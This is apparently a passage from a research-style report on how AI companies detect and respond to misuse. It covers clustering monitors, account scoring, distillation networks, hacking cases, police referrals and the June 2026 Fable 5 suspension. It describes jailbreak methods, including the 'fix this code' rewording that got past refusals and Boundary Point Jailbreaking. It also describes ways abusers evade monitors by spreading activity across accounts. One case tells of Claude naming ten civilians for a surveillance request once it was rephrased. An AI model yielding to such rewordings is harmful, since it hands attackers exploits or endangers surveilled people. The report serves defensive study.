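In one case, Clio revealed a large group of accounts all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them. Clio also showed that the live classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

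Clio needs many similar conversations to form a group, so it can miss a single, extremely dangerous one. It also does not analyse conversations from trusted organisations with zero-retention contracts. Tamkin and colleagues treat its groups as leads, and Anthropic did not use them to ban accounts automatically.

Brown and colleagues adapted grouping to live traffic. Their monitor gives each new request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When the sum of the highest scores in a group exceeds a threshold, a language model reads the suspicious requests together. About 99 per cent of traffic is not noticeably delayed. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 66 per cent of distributed attacks, while a standard monitor with the same false-positive rate caught 55 per cent.

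That rate was 1.47 per cent of harmless conversations, which would mean 147,000 wrongful refusals at a company with 10 million conversations a day. Harmful requests are probably much rarer in real traffic than in this experiment, and the monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The method therefore looks more useful for choosing what to investigate than for blocking requests. When six testers attacked the monitor for two months, it unexpectedly caught many ordinary jailbreaks too, because the testers reused variations of the same trick on different accounts.

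### Adding up weak evidence

An account score combines signs that prove little individually, such as a disposable email address or a question about a sensitive subject. Bayes' rule shows how to combine them. Start with the odds that any account is abusive, then multiply by how much likelier each signal is to come from an abuser than from an honest user. If every signal is five times likelier from an abuser, then

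odds after n signals = prior odds × 5ⁿ

With prior odds of 1 to 100,000, the results are:

| Independent signals | Odds that the account is abusive | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 100,000 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 1 to 20,000 | 0.005% |
| 4 | 1 to 160 | 0.6% |
| 6 | 1 to 6.4 | 14% |
| 8 | 3.9 to 1 | 80% |

Eight signals together make abuse likely, even though each is nearly worthless alone. If the attacker spreads them over eight accounts, however, the odds of abuse for each account stay at 1 to 20,000. The company can reach a probability of 80 per cent only if it can tell that the eight accounts belong to the same attacker.

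The multiplication also assumes that the signals are independent, meaning that one signal does not make another more likely, either among honest users or among abusers. Suppose the eight signals are really four facts, each counted twice, as when two colleagues share both a payment card and a network address because they work in the same office. The correct odds are then 1 to 160, and the probability is 0.6 per cent.

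An innocent occupation can distort the calculation even more. A security consultant's job may lead them to hide their location, pay with a virtual card, work at night and ask about flaws in networks. If 1 in 10,000 honest accounts shows all eight signals for such reasons, a company with 10 million accounts has about 1,000 of them. It has only about 100 abusers. Even if every abuser also showed all eight signals, an account showing them would have at most a 9 per cent chance of being abusive.

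A company can check for this problem by measuring how often signals occur together in accounts its reviewers have already cleared. Even when a score of 80 per cent is correct, one in five accounts with that score is innocent, which is a good reason to have a person review an account before anyone loses access.

### Mass copying of a model's answers

Distillation shows how much can depend on linking accounts. It means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, and it is a standard technique when the stronger model's owner agrees. Illicit distillation does this covertly and on an industrial scale. The copied exchanges often concern coding, data analysis or reasoning, which are also what honest customers ask about. Anthropic attributes the following traffic to Chinese AI developers:

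| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Approximate daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Moonshot's traffic would have been especially hard to spot one account at a time. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, passed off Claude's answers as those of its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, and real people had written them for ordinary purposes.

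Other campaigns left clearer traces in the text. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that told Claude to write out its reasoning, and a classifier can learn to recognise such instructions. But blocking requests or banning accounts one by one achieves little against an organisation with thousands more accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic therefore looks for irregularities in account data that point to a common network, tries to identify the organisation behind it and then acts against all its accounts.

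Outsiders can't check these attributions because they rest on Anthropic's private records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so dividing the traffic among companies may involve some guesswork. It is easier to establish from such records that large coordinated networks exist than to identify who ordered each request.

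### Identity checks and vetted access

Linking accounts is harder when an abuser can easily replace them. If Anthropic sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. This makes accounts harder to replace, but it doesn't prove who is using them. In one extortion case, attackers used a company's stolen API key for about three weeks. Many people can also use a single account. Anthropic found one that a reseller was sharing among more than a dozen unrelated customers, so a score for that account would have mixed evidence about all of them.

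Identity also matters for experts whose legitimate work looks dangerous. Security professionals with a defensive purpose can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives them access to Opus 5 with fewer restrictions on hacking requests. The program does not yet cover the newer Opus 5.5. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to Anthropic's most capable models for their own research.

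Two biology cases in Anthropic's September report illustrate why it wants such programmes. Researchers used Claude to design or modify toxins, largely with the stated aim of developing medicines such as painkillers, but the same methods could produce poisons. The classifiers let most of the work through because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, and these were specialists working on new substances. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 for evading its regional restrictions, not for the toxin work.

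Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer frontier abilities in biology is through programmes for trusted users, backed by stored records. The cases show that the text of a request may not reveal its purpose, but they don't show that vetting users' institutions would reveal it, because both projects belonged to state-supported research programmes and their researchers could have presented impressive credentials. Vetting also favours established laboratories over independent researchers, who may have nobody to vouch for them.

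### The privacy of stored conversations

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers' secrets. Stored conversations can leak, and a company or government could later use them for purposes the user never agreed to. The conversations can also contain data from people who never chose to use the company's service. Through the forwarded requests, Anthropic received passwords, company documents and surveillance footage of one person in Chengdu, from people who thought they were using Moonshot or DeepSeek.

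One reply is to show analysts only aggregate results. For general research, Clio omits personal details from its summaries, discards groups of conversations that come from too few accounts, and has a model check what remains. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, and in spring 2026 let three outside institutions use it to study how people use Claude. Each institution's run covered about 250,000 conversations, and Anthropic checked every resulting group by hand before sharing it.

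In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed that these protections can all fail at once. They ran a local copy of Clio on artificial medical conversations mixed with real chats on other subjects, and planted conversations of their own. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they could extract the medical history from up to 65 per cent of the target conversations, almost always correctly. The share fell when Clio analysed more conversations at once.

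Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack would be but acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. A later outside audit failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an outsider who both plants conversations and reads the published results. No one has shown that the attack works on the live system, where an attacker might have to plant a very large number of conversations. Still, the experiment is good evidence against relying on a model to remove private details.

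When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, aggregation does little to protect users' privacy. Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and staff can trace results back to accounts to find the ones involved. Privacy then depends on how few people have access and whether anyone checks how they use it. Businesses can get stronger protection by holding the data or the encryption keys themselves, but ordinary users have to trust the company's internal rules.

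Deleting records after a fixed time limits the damage from a leak, but it also leaves investigators with less to examine. If records are deleted after 30 days, investigators can see at most about a third of a project spread evenly over three months at any one time, unless earlier parts were flagged and kept.

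## Investigations, account bans and warnings to others

Software can find suspicious accounts, but people usually have to work out what the owners were doing. In this work, called threat intelligence, investigators examine who is behind misuse, how they operate and what they want. It is slow, so companies reserve it for a small share of the accounts their systems flag.

### From the first flag to a closed case

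Leads from outside Anthropic can reveal misuse that the classifiers missed. If a security firm finds malware that Claude seems to have written, for example, Anthropic can search its records for the account that asked for it.

OpenAI has described how it handles a flag on ChatGPT. A trained reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. A ban may cover the user's other accounts, and OpenAI tries to stop the person from opening new ones. The user can appeal. If there are signs of serious harm outside the chat, investigators assess the risk against a set of criteria and may notify the police.

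A company can ban an account without knowing who owns it. Attribution, or identifying the people responsible, matters more when the company wants to find related accounts or warn someone. It often relies on ordinary details. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts that drafted emails for a supposed consultancy in Hong Kong. The users wrote to ChatGPT in the simplified characters typical of mainland China and were active during mainland office hours, so OpenAI concluded that they probably worked there.

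Skill used to be another clue to an attacker's identity, because only governments and a few criminal groups could run a complex hacking campaign. Anthropic now considers skill an unreliable clue. The company investigated a group that targeted roughly fifty organisations and searched for unknown software flaws around the clock, and it identified two of the group's members as undergraduates at a Chinese university.

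Once Anthropic's investigators understand a case, they ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the classifiers and usage rules.

### Two hacking cases from September 2026

Anthropic's September report labels each group with a number. GTG-20006 is a group whose methods and targets resemble those of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. One of its operators, a Russian speaker, used the name JackPoterz.

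The group used AI at every stage of its work, so investigators could see its plans and their results. The investigators identified more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. It targeted the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. AI agents checked whether security products had recognised the group's malware and, if so, rewrote the malware.

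Microsoft's threat intelligence team had also seen part of this operation. The group broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi in order to reach hotel guests, and the team published a report on that method in July. Anthropic's case study gives no date for the first flag, so it is unclear how much the group stole before Anthropic noticed, but the group used AI to extract and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, which suggests it had been active for some time.

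GTG-50014 is a looser set of criminals. Anthropic suspects they are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to force the company to pay a ransom. At an airline, they gained access to systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. They also broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

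During these break-ins they also stole their victims' API keys for AI models, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Over about three weeks, they used one of these keys to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity service and continue their attack on a nonprofit. One of them also used the key to develop an online shop, disguised as a French police site, for stolen payment cards.

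Three weeks is a long time for these criminals, who in another break-in went from a single stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. But misuse of a stolen key is hard to notice because the requests seem to come from an ordinary paying customer. A lone political hacker described in the same report ran a campaign on stolen keys for a month, mixing requests with those of the keys' owners. A sudden change in what a customer's software asks for may be one of the few visible signs of misuse.

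A ban alone does not resolve a case in which a customer's key was stolen. If Anthropic blocks the key, the customer's own software stops working too, and the thieves may still be inside the customer's network. Anthropic says it banned the accounts involved in GTG-50014 and worked with authorities, other companies and the victims to repair the damage.

### What the study of 832 banned accounts found

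Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence about ordinary misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers selected accounts with enough detail about what the user had done, summarised the activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations.

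They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds points for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. Because the points are added rather than multiplied, a zero in one category doesn't make the whole score zero. For example, an account that produced working malware still gets a substantial score even if nobody knows of a victim.

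| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Accounts that used Claude to develop malware | 67% |
| Accounts that used it to move between machines inside a victim's network | 6.5% |
| Average risk score, all accounts | 46.8 |
| Average risk score, accounts that moved between machines | 56.4 |
| Medium risk or higher, first six months | 33% |
| Medium risk or higher, second six months | 56% |

Most users wanted help with preparation, and the few who used Claude inside a victim's network had higher scores. This may partly reflect how the score works, since moving through a network is itself a sign of harm. The user's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), so it explains about 8 per cent of the variation.

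The number of methods an account used was not a much better guide to its risk. GTG-1002, the espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025, received the maximum risk score of 100 after breaking into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It used 30 methods, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It stood out because it had Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence and decide which data to collect. Anthropic is therefore developing ways to detect long chains of automated steps. By September 2026, it had seen every type of attacker it investigated use Claude this way.

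The study is better evidence of what these 832 users did than of a growing threat. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk scores. Changes in which accounts had enough detail to study could also have affected it. The sample leaves out people Anthropic never caught and people who used other companies' models, so it can't show how common misuse is. The study also has no comparison group of honest accounts, so it is hard to know how often a classifier based on its findings would flag security testers, who use many of the same methods.

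### OpenAI's cases and other companies' investigators

OpenAI's February cases involve more fraud and political manipulation. In one, a network probably based in Cambodia used ChatGPT and an automated chatbot to run a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. The network probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. Some of the users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice, which made attribution easier.

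OpenAI estimated the harm mainly from what the scammers typed, including daily reports on how much each victim might still pay. It could not check these figures. Scammers may exaggerate to impress their bosses, and a developer usually can't see whether the money arrived.

Another February case began with one account linked to Chinese law enforcement. Its user asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports also described a much larger effort to silence critics in China and abroad, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI then searched public sources and found online activity consistent with some of the methods described.

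OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that grew in a similar way, from AI-generated social media posts to a supposed research institute in Israel. The institute's website contained copied academic work and an index that favoured Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

Microsoft's report on the hotel Wi-Fi attacks shows that a company can also investigate AI-assisted crime by starting from its effects on victims. The teams at Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers are difficult to compare with those at Anthropic and OpenAI because companies have no common standard for reporting their investigations, and a company may investigate misuse without publishing its cases.

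### What a ban stops

A ban works best when it comes early. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) describes a state-linked operation that had prepared more than 255 fake social media accounts. Anthropic banned the operators and found no evidence that they had used the accounts on real targets before the ban. The operators could still use the finished accounts, but would need another tool to write the posts.

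A ban disrupts an operation more if the operation's software still needs the model. A surveillance system that sends every newspaper article to Claude for a summary stops working when Anthropic closes the account, at least until the operator connects another model. Software that Claude only helped write keeps running. In one Chinese case, an operator had used Claude while building a surveillance system that ran entirely on a local model. Anthropic banned the account but could not switch the system off.

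Determined users also return after being banned. Groups with thousands of accounts can expect to lose some and carry on with others, as Alibaba did when it quickly moved to a second pool. Even one person can get around a ban by opening a new account, and the company may not notice until much later.

Banning an abuser alerts them that the company has noticed and prevents investigators from seeing what they do next. Waiting could reveal more accounts and victims, but the abuser might use the model to do more harm in the meantime. A long wait is hard to justify during an active break-in.

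### Warning other companies and the targets of surveillance

A banned user may move to a competitor, which then needs to know what to look for. Anthropic shares technical identifiers and intelligence with industry partners and authorities where it considers this appropriate. Identifiers such as a server's network address can let another company search its own records without seeing anyone's conversations, but they go out of date quickly because attackers can rent new servers. Descriptions of how a group works may stay useful longer but are harder to turn into an automatic check.

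Companies have done less to warn people whom governments use AI to watch. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) gives two examples of such surveillance from Anthropic's report. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to create a system that collects data from mobile phone operators and builds files on people. In China, an intelligence office for religious affairs replaced many teams of analysts with a single office, where an AI assistant helped produce thousands of investigations a month.

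In October 2026, three researchers from Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that studies digital surveillance, responded to the report in the online journal *Just Security*. They credited Anthropic with reporting in unusual detail and stopping several operations before large-scale use. But they argued that AI companies should also notify affected communities, citing United Nations principles under which businesses must address human rights harms they are involved in.

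Google and Apple already warn their users when state-backed hackers have targeted them, and can send the warning to the user's account. But a person whom a government uses Claude to investigate may never have used Claude, and Anthropic might have only a name from a document. The researchers therefore recommend warning whole communities, in languages and formats that their members understand.

A community warning does not require finding each person, but it may be too vague to act on. Exiled journalists who learn only that a government is watching people like them may become more afraid without being any safer. A direct warning could include which accounts the operators had studied, but a mistaken attribution could alarm people for nothing, and a message to someone still inside the country could endanger them. Companies could reduce these problems by working through organisations that already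 help exiles with digital security, since these often know how to reach people safely and what advice they can use.

Warnings are most clearly needed when the model has already produced something about identifiable people. In one case in China, Claude refused to write a surveillance report but, after the user rephrased the request, gave guidance that named ten civilians. As of November 8, *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* had found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI to the researchers' proposals.

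### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at her former school (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). She then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

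Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26. An automated system had detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers had considered banning it and referring it to the police. According to O'Leary (2026), OpenAI did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules then required for a referral. After the police released the attacker's name, the company discovered she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

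O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible several months before the letter. OpenAI could now refer a user who had not mentioned a target, a method or a time, and under the new criteria it would have referred the account it banned in June. Global News asked exactly when the change took effect and got no answer. OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

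The families and the province are suing OpenAI. By September, plaintiffs had filed 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia sued separately on September 21, alleging that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the police and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders overruled them. If so, OpenAI had detected the warning sign, and the failure was the decision not to report it. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, notes that no court has tested the allegations.

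OpenAI has asked the US court to dismiss dozens of the families' claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where many witnesses and records are. The province replies that OpenAI's decision not to report the account was made in the United States. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier also blames OpenAI for leaving mediation.

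The province's claim that one phone call could have prevented the attack is hard to judge. Eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, and what the police could have done in June depends on what the shooter had written. OpenAI refused to give the province the conversations. Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* reported in December on a 90-page complaint that describes some of them. Violent stories are weak evidence by themselves, since many harmless people ask for them, but reviewers may also have seen more specific warning signs.

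### When a company should call the police

One referral in 2026 probably prevented violence. In March, a Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month and described where he would wait for her. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and local police arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation, a Korean news site reported (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). His lawyer said he owned no guns, so he might not have carried out the plan.

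This case supports police referrals in general more than it supports the looser criteria. The man had named a target, a method and a time, so he would probably have met the old criteria too. The looser criteria matter for people who write about violence without a clear plan. That group includes some future attackers and presumably far more people who are angry, ill or writing fiction.

For someone in that larger group, a referral can bring armed officers to their door and leave a police record that outlasts the misunderstanding. People who fear this may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including those it might have persuaded to seek help. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argued that companies should be more transparent about their practices instead of reporting more users to the police.

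Any employer may report threats to its staff, but an AI company may also apply a lower standard for reporting users to the police when it is the one being threatened. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) found that Anthropic had filed at least nine police reports during the year about threats to its staff and offices, five of them about threats made in conversations with Claude. The company gave the police identifying information about the users even when its own security staff doubted that the threats were credible.

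Earlier referral to the police is easiest to justify for people whom human reviewers have already banned over violence and who then return under a new account. They are far fewer than the users who trigger an automated flag, and their return is a further warning sign. Banning them without a referral may also remove the only outsider who knew about the danger. For less specific concerns, a company could have mental health experts assess the conversation before contacting the police, as OpenAI already does in difficult cases.

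OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026). That is more than two a day, but OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison. Judging whether the new criteria work well would also require knowing how many referrals led the police to a real danger, how many were groundless, and how many violent users OpenAI had reviewed but not reported.

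## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the case for continuous monitoring

Banning an account stops one abuser but doesn't stop others from using the same jailbreak. Someone then has to decide whether to keep the model available while the developer repairs the safeguard. In June 2026, the US government forced that decision for Claude Fable 5 by imposing export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline for about 18 days. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model.

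### From the release to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and met no objection. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested the new model's safeguards and soon found a way past them.

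*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the next few days from interviews with people on various sides. Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

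On Friday, June 12, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said officials called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic kept them running and argued its case.

At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

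US export rules count giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 pm it had switched off both models for everyone.

### What the Amazon researchers did

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who founded Luta Security. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it, and she described the researchers' method in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and wrote some new code with deliberate flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but it wrote repairs when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn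 its output into scripts that tested those repairs.

A repair can help an attacker because it shows where the flaw was. A script that tests the repair may also show how to trigger the flaw. Anthropic reported that in one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit.

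This is good evidence that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless. The researchers used known and planted flaws. An attacker who made the same request about harder code might have learned of flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work and to none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in the report.

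Moussouris went further and argued that Fable 5 had done exactly what it should, since defenders constantly ask for repairs and for tests that confirm them. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) describes an open letter against the controls, signed by about 100 security professionals. They argued that other models could do similar work and that the order took a valuable tool away from defenders. Moussouris signed it too, but by her account her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report, so their signatures are better evidence of how they valued such models than of how serious this jailbreak was.

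### The retrained classifier and the return

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but two days later the talks were at an impasse. Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that recognises the technique. On June 26 the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a group of US companies and federal agencies. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the size of the group at more than 100. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

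The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. The 99 per cent figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles a version reworded to evade it. The US government's CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that judgement included the old safeguards, it supports Anthropic's view that the jailbreak had not broken them badly.

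The repair made the classifier flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding. It may also have done little to stop users from finding the flaws in Amazon's report, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find them too. Blocking is more useful when only Fable 5 could find the flaws in the code.

The return came with conditions. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also promised to staff its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and opened a new channel for outside researchers.

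Amazon welcomed the model's return. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, Amy Herzog, security chief of Amazon's cloud business, wrote that its testers had helped strengthen the safeguards. She did not say how serious the original finding had been.

### What remains in dispute

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account the day after the order, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the government reluctantly imposed the controls after he declined. Sacks argued that a bypass that let people use a cyberweapon could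 hardly be minor.

This position was partly reasonable on June 12. Anthropic had called models of this class too dangerous to release without strong safeguards, and officials with a day-old report could not know how far the bypass went. They worried more about the ability behind the safeguards than about the few flaws found so far. One official told Axios that the government did not consider other models a national security threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

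Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that recalling models on that basis would essentially stop every developer from releasing new ones. The later tests on weaker models support Anthropic's view of how serious the demonstrated flaws were. Its account of the order's timing is harder to verify. Officials say they spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model, while the company's source says no warning came before the ultimatum. Either way, Anthropic received a request to take the model down and kept it running until the order arrived.

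Whether Anthropic also refused to fix the jailbreak depends partly on what counts as a fix. Moussouris thought nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic later blocked the technique with a classifier, which caused more false alarms. It could not realistically have trained and tested that classifier in 90 minutes, though switching off the model in that time was possible.

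Reports of Chinese involvement are weaker than they first seemed. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one unnamed person who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It was unclear which group this was or how it had gained access. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) described the same report as saying that the group had used Amazon's jailbreak, but Albergotti's updated article mentions only access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised possible Chinese involvement when they discussed the jailbreak.

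The suspicion may have concerned an ordinary customer. In early June Anthropic had expanded Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos for defensive work. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations and then learned of about 50 more. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* relays a report that the White House suspected one of them, South Korea's largest mobile operator SK Telecom, of ties to China. SK Telecom denies this. Anthropic cut off the operator's access on request, days before the order. None of these reports contains evidence that a Chinese group used the jailbreak.

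It is also unclear how much the jailbreak influenced the order. The Washington Post reported that officials had been considering export controls for several weeks, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* described Amazon's finding as the last straw and noted that Amazon's founder owns the Post. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it, S&P Global (2026) reported.

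The terms of the order fit a concern about who had access better than a concern about a jailbreak. Nobody needed Amazon's technique to get hacking help from Mythos 5, because Anthropic had already lifted some of its safeguards. And if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would have let Americans, including criminals, keep using Fable 5 with the weakness unrepaired. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means technology reaching people who are not supposed to have it. The phrase is standard, so it proves little by itself, but it is consistent with a broader worry than one jailbreak.

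### Why the speed of discovery matters

More jailbreaks will follow, regardless of who was right in June. CNAS describes a method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the UK's AISI developed in February 2026. An attacker starts with harmful requests that the safeguards block, then distorts the text with random noise until some versions get through. The attacker uses the share that gets through as a score for improving the attack text, and gradually removes the noise until the jailbreak works on the undistorted requests. The method doesn't require access to the model's internal numbers.

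In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. It found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days. Users will also discover abilities that nobody tested for before release. A security specialist quoted in Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* concluded that the better long-term measure of a safeguard is how quickly its provider finds and deals with new bypasses.

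A simple calculation shows why. The number of times attackers can use a jailbreak is roughly

exposure = successful uses per day × (days until discovery + days until repair)

Suppose attackers succeed 20 times a day:

| Response | Days until discovery | Days until repair or shutdown | Successful uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow discovery, then repair | 45 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Slow discovery, then immediate withdrawal | 45 | 0 | 900 |
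| Fast discovery, slower repair | 2 | 5 | 140 |
| Fast discovery and repair | 2 | 1 | 60 |

Withdrawing a model prevents further use but can't undo earlier misuse. If the jailbreak is discovered late, withdrawing the model immediately prevents only 100 of the 1,000 uses. Finding the jailbreak in two days and repairing it in one prevents 940, and honest users keep access throughout.

The advantage grows if the jailbreak spreads. If it is used 20 times on the first day and daily uses double every ten days, it would be used about 8,600 times in 50 days and about 64 times in three days.

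The formula counts how often a jailbreak is used but doesn't measure how much harm it does. If Anthropic was right that other models could do whatever Amazon's technique unlocked, then even 1,000 uses would have added little danger. But a jailbreak that helped novices make a biological weapon could be disastrous after very few uses. Developers therefore also need a way to grade how serious each jailbreak is.

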